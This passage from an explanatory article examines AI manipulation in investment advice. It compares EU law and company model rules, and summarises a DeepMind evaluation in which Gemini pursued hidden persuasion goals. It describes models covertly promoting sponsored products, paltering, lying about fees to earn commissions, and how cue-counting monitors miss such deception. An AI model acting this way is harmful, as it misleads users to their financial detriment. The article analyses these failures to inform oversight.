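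Article 86 of the AI Act adds a similar right for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. It applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

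It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, just before most of the Act was due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this delay concerns the first three sections of Chapter III, while the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

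Neither right is likely to help Ana. Both give people a claim to a faithful explanation when someone else uses a system to decide something about them, such as whether to lend them money. The assistant only advises Ana, and she makes the investment decision herself, so she has to rely on the rules against misleading her when its explanation is designed to sell her something.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

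Companies that train language models also write rules for them. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec (December 2025 version). Under both sets of rules, manipulation can be wrong even without significant harm, so they cover cases that the AI Act does not.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The rule on appeals gives sensible results in two of the hard cases. Pictures of diseased lungs are accurate and relevant to a smoker's decision. Photographs of pensioners in cold flats may be accurate, but they are irrelevant to the choice between two funds with different fees. The constitution also rules out paltering, which means creating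 false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

It also includes a disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. For Ana, the disclosure would be something like "I left out the fees because they would have put you off fund A," and an assistant that said this would probably lose the sale.

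Like hiddenness, the disclosure test works better as a warning sign than as a definition, because manipulation can be open. The test wouldn't stop the colleague who drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic and makes no secret of why. It also depends on what the model is comfortable disclosing. If training has taught a model that commissions are normal, it may be comfortable disclosing one that would anger customers. Asking whether the user would object seems safer than asking whether the model would mind telling her.

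The Model Spec leads to a similar result. By default, the model shouldn't lie or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The sentence about Fund A's 5% return breaks this rule because it leaves out the fund's fee. The Model Spec also forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. But the honesty rule applies more directly to Ana's case, because the agenda there belongs to the business that deployed the assistant.

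Anthropic's constitution explicitly allows such businesses to restrict what Claude does, for instance by having it discuss only their own products, but forbids them to turn it against its users. An investment company could therefore build an assistant that covers only its own funds, but could not tell it to swap the fees.

These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply, so testing is needed to learn what they do. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, models from both companies covertly promoted sponsored books when the researchers instructed them to.

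### An evaluation with 10,101 people

In one such test, Google DeepMind examined its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues. Under these definitions, a text is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to have such an effect by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The newer paper adds that manipulation is deliberate, but its measurements do not depend on what the model intended.

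The experiments measure two kinds of harm separately. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt changes what they believe or do, to their detriment. Akbulut and colleagues look for effects smaller than the AI Act's "significant harm" because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The Commission's guidelines handle this cumulative harm badly.

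The participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the investment task, they divided a hypothetical sum (1,000 dollars in the US) between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns. Then they entered one of three conditions:

- a chat with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics
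- a chat with the model, which had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive or invent facts
- a set of cards to read, with no AI, that also favoured one side.

Afterwards they gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. Investors could ask to see a financial adviser, and could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy.

To measure the process, a second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, or cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The model had a goal to reach in both cases, so the lower figure doesn't show how often it manipulates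 people in ordinary use.

To measure outcomes, the researchers compared each chat condition with the cards by means of an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 people stake their bonus after a chat and 25 of 100 do so after reading the cards. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{40/60}{25/75} = 2$$

so the odds of staking the bonus are twice as high after a chat. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The statistical tests gave these results:

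| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing opinion became stronger** | Both chats beat the cards | Instructed chat highest, then the other chat, then the cards | Chat without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
| **Opinion switched sides** | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Instructed chat beat the other two |
| **Agreed to a first step, such as seeing an adviser** | Both chats beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
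| **Committed money** | No significant difference | Both chats beat the cards | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Its built-in caution about health may have made its conversations dull, since participants found it more repetitive there. The cards, which were made to look like focus-group reviews in the health task, were also unusually convincing. Results in India often differed from those in the UK and the US, so a company that tests its model in one country can't assume the results hold in another.

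### Whether manipulative cues predict success

In the policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the assistant was instructed to manipulate, but people changed their minds no more often than in the chat without those instructions. In finance and health, the instructions made a significant difference on only a few of the measures. Counting cues is therefore not a reliable way to judge an assistant's influence.

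People were less likely to move towards the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the causation may be reversed. A model might use guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked a little.

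The comparison between the two chats is more reliable because participants were assigned at random. But both versions of the model argued for one side while hiding that this was their task, so the comparison tests whether crude tactics add much to hidden one-sided advocacy. Mostly they didn't, which fits the book experiment, where success was associated with flat descriptions of the competing books and added reservations about them. Neither would count as one of the eight cues.

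The experiment also had no honest chatbot that presented both sides. An odds ratio above 1 therefore means that chatting swayed people more than one-sided cards did, which could be because they asked questions and understood the subject better. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this for the finance task, and they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from persuasion. Participants also had no single right answer, since a cautious person may do well to choose the stable fund and a bolder one the risky fund. A pair of funds like Ana's, where one is plainly better for the stated goal, would show whether the chat left people worse off.

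### The four versions of the advice under each standard

The table below applies these standards to the four explanations from the earlier comparison of Ana's funds. It assumes that Ana has 10,000 euros to invest and that the assistant knows the facts, so the false claims aren't typing errors. The legal verdicts are estimates because no court has ruled on such a case.

| Standard | "Buy B, its fee is lower" (true, serves Ana) | "Buy B, it earned more before fees" (false, serves Ana) | "Buy A, it earned 5% before fees" (true, serves the commission) | "Buy A, its fee is lower" (false, serves the commission) |
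|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carli and colleagues' three cases** | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| **AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)** | Allowed | Allowed, no significant harm | Probably allowed, loss too small | Probably allowed, loss too small |
| **EU consumer law** | Allowed | Probably misleading | Probably misleading | Misleading |
| **Rights to an explanation (GDPR, Article 86)** | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
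| **Anthropic's constitution** | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **OpenAI's Model Spec** | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **The eight cues** | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Whether the AI Act prohibits the assistant's false sentence about the fee depends on how much money Ana has. With 300,000 euros she would lose about 17,760 euros, and the same sentence might well be illegal under Article 5(1)(a). It makes sense for a penalty to depend on the damage, but the assistant treats her the same way in both cases.

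El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, on which the test rests, includes misrepresenting information, so the lie about the fee in the last row is manipulation. But a search for the eight cues would miss it, because the lie doesn't appeal to fear or guilt, promise anything or set a deadline. Measuring changes of opinion wouldn't catch it either, since any move towards the recommended fund counts as a success, whether that fund is A or B.

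The results reverse when the problem is pressure. If the assistant recommends B with the correct fees but sends the photographs of cold pensioners every morning, none of Carli and colleagues' three cases applies, and the AI Act probably allows the messages because Ana gains. The cue search, however, would flag an appeal to fear in the first message. To catch both problems, a provider would have to search its assistant's messages for such tactics and check the fees, including any the assistant never mentions, against the fund documents.
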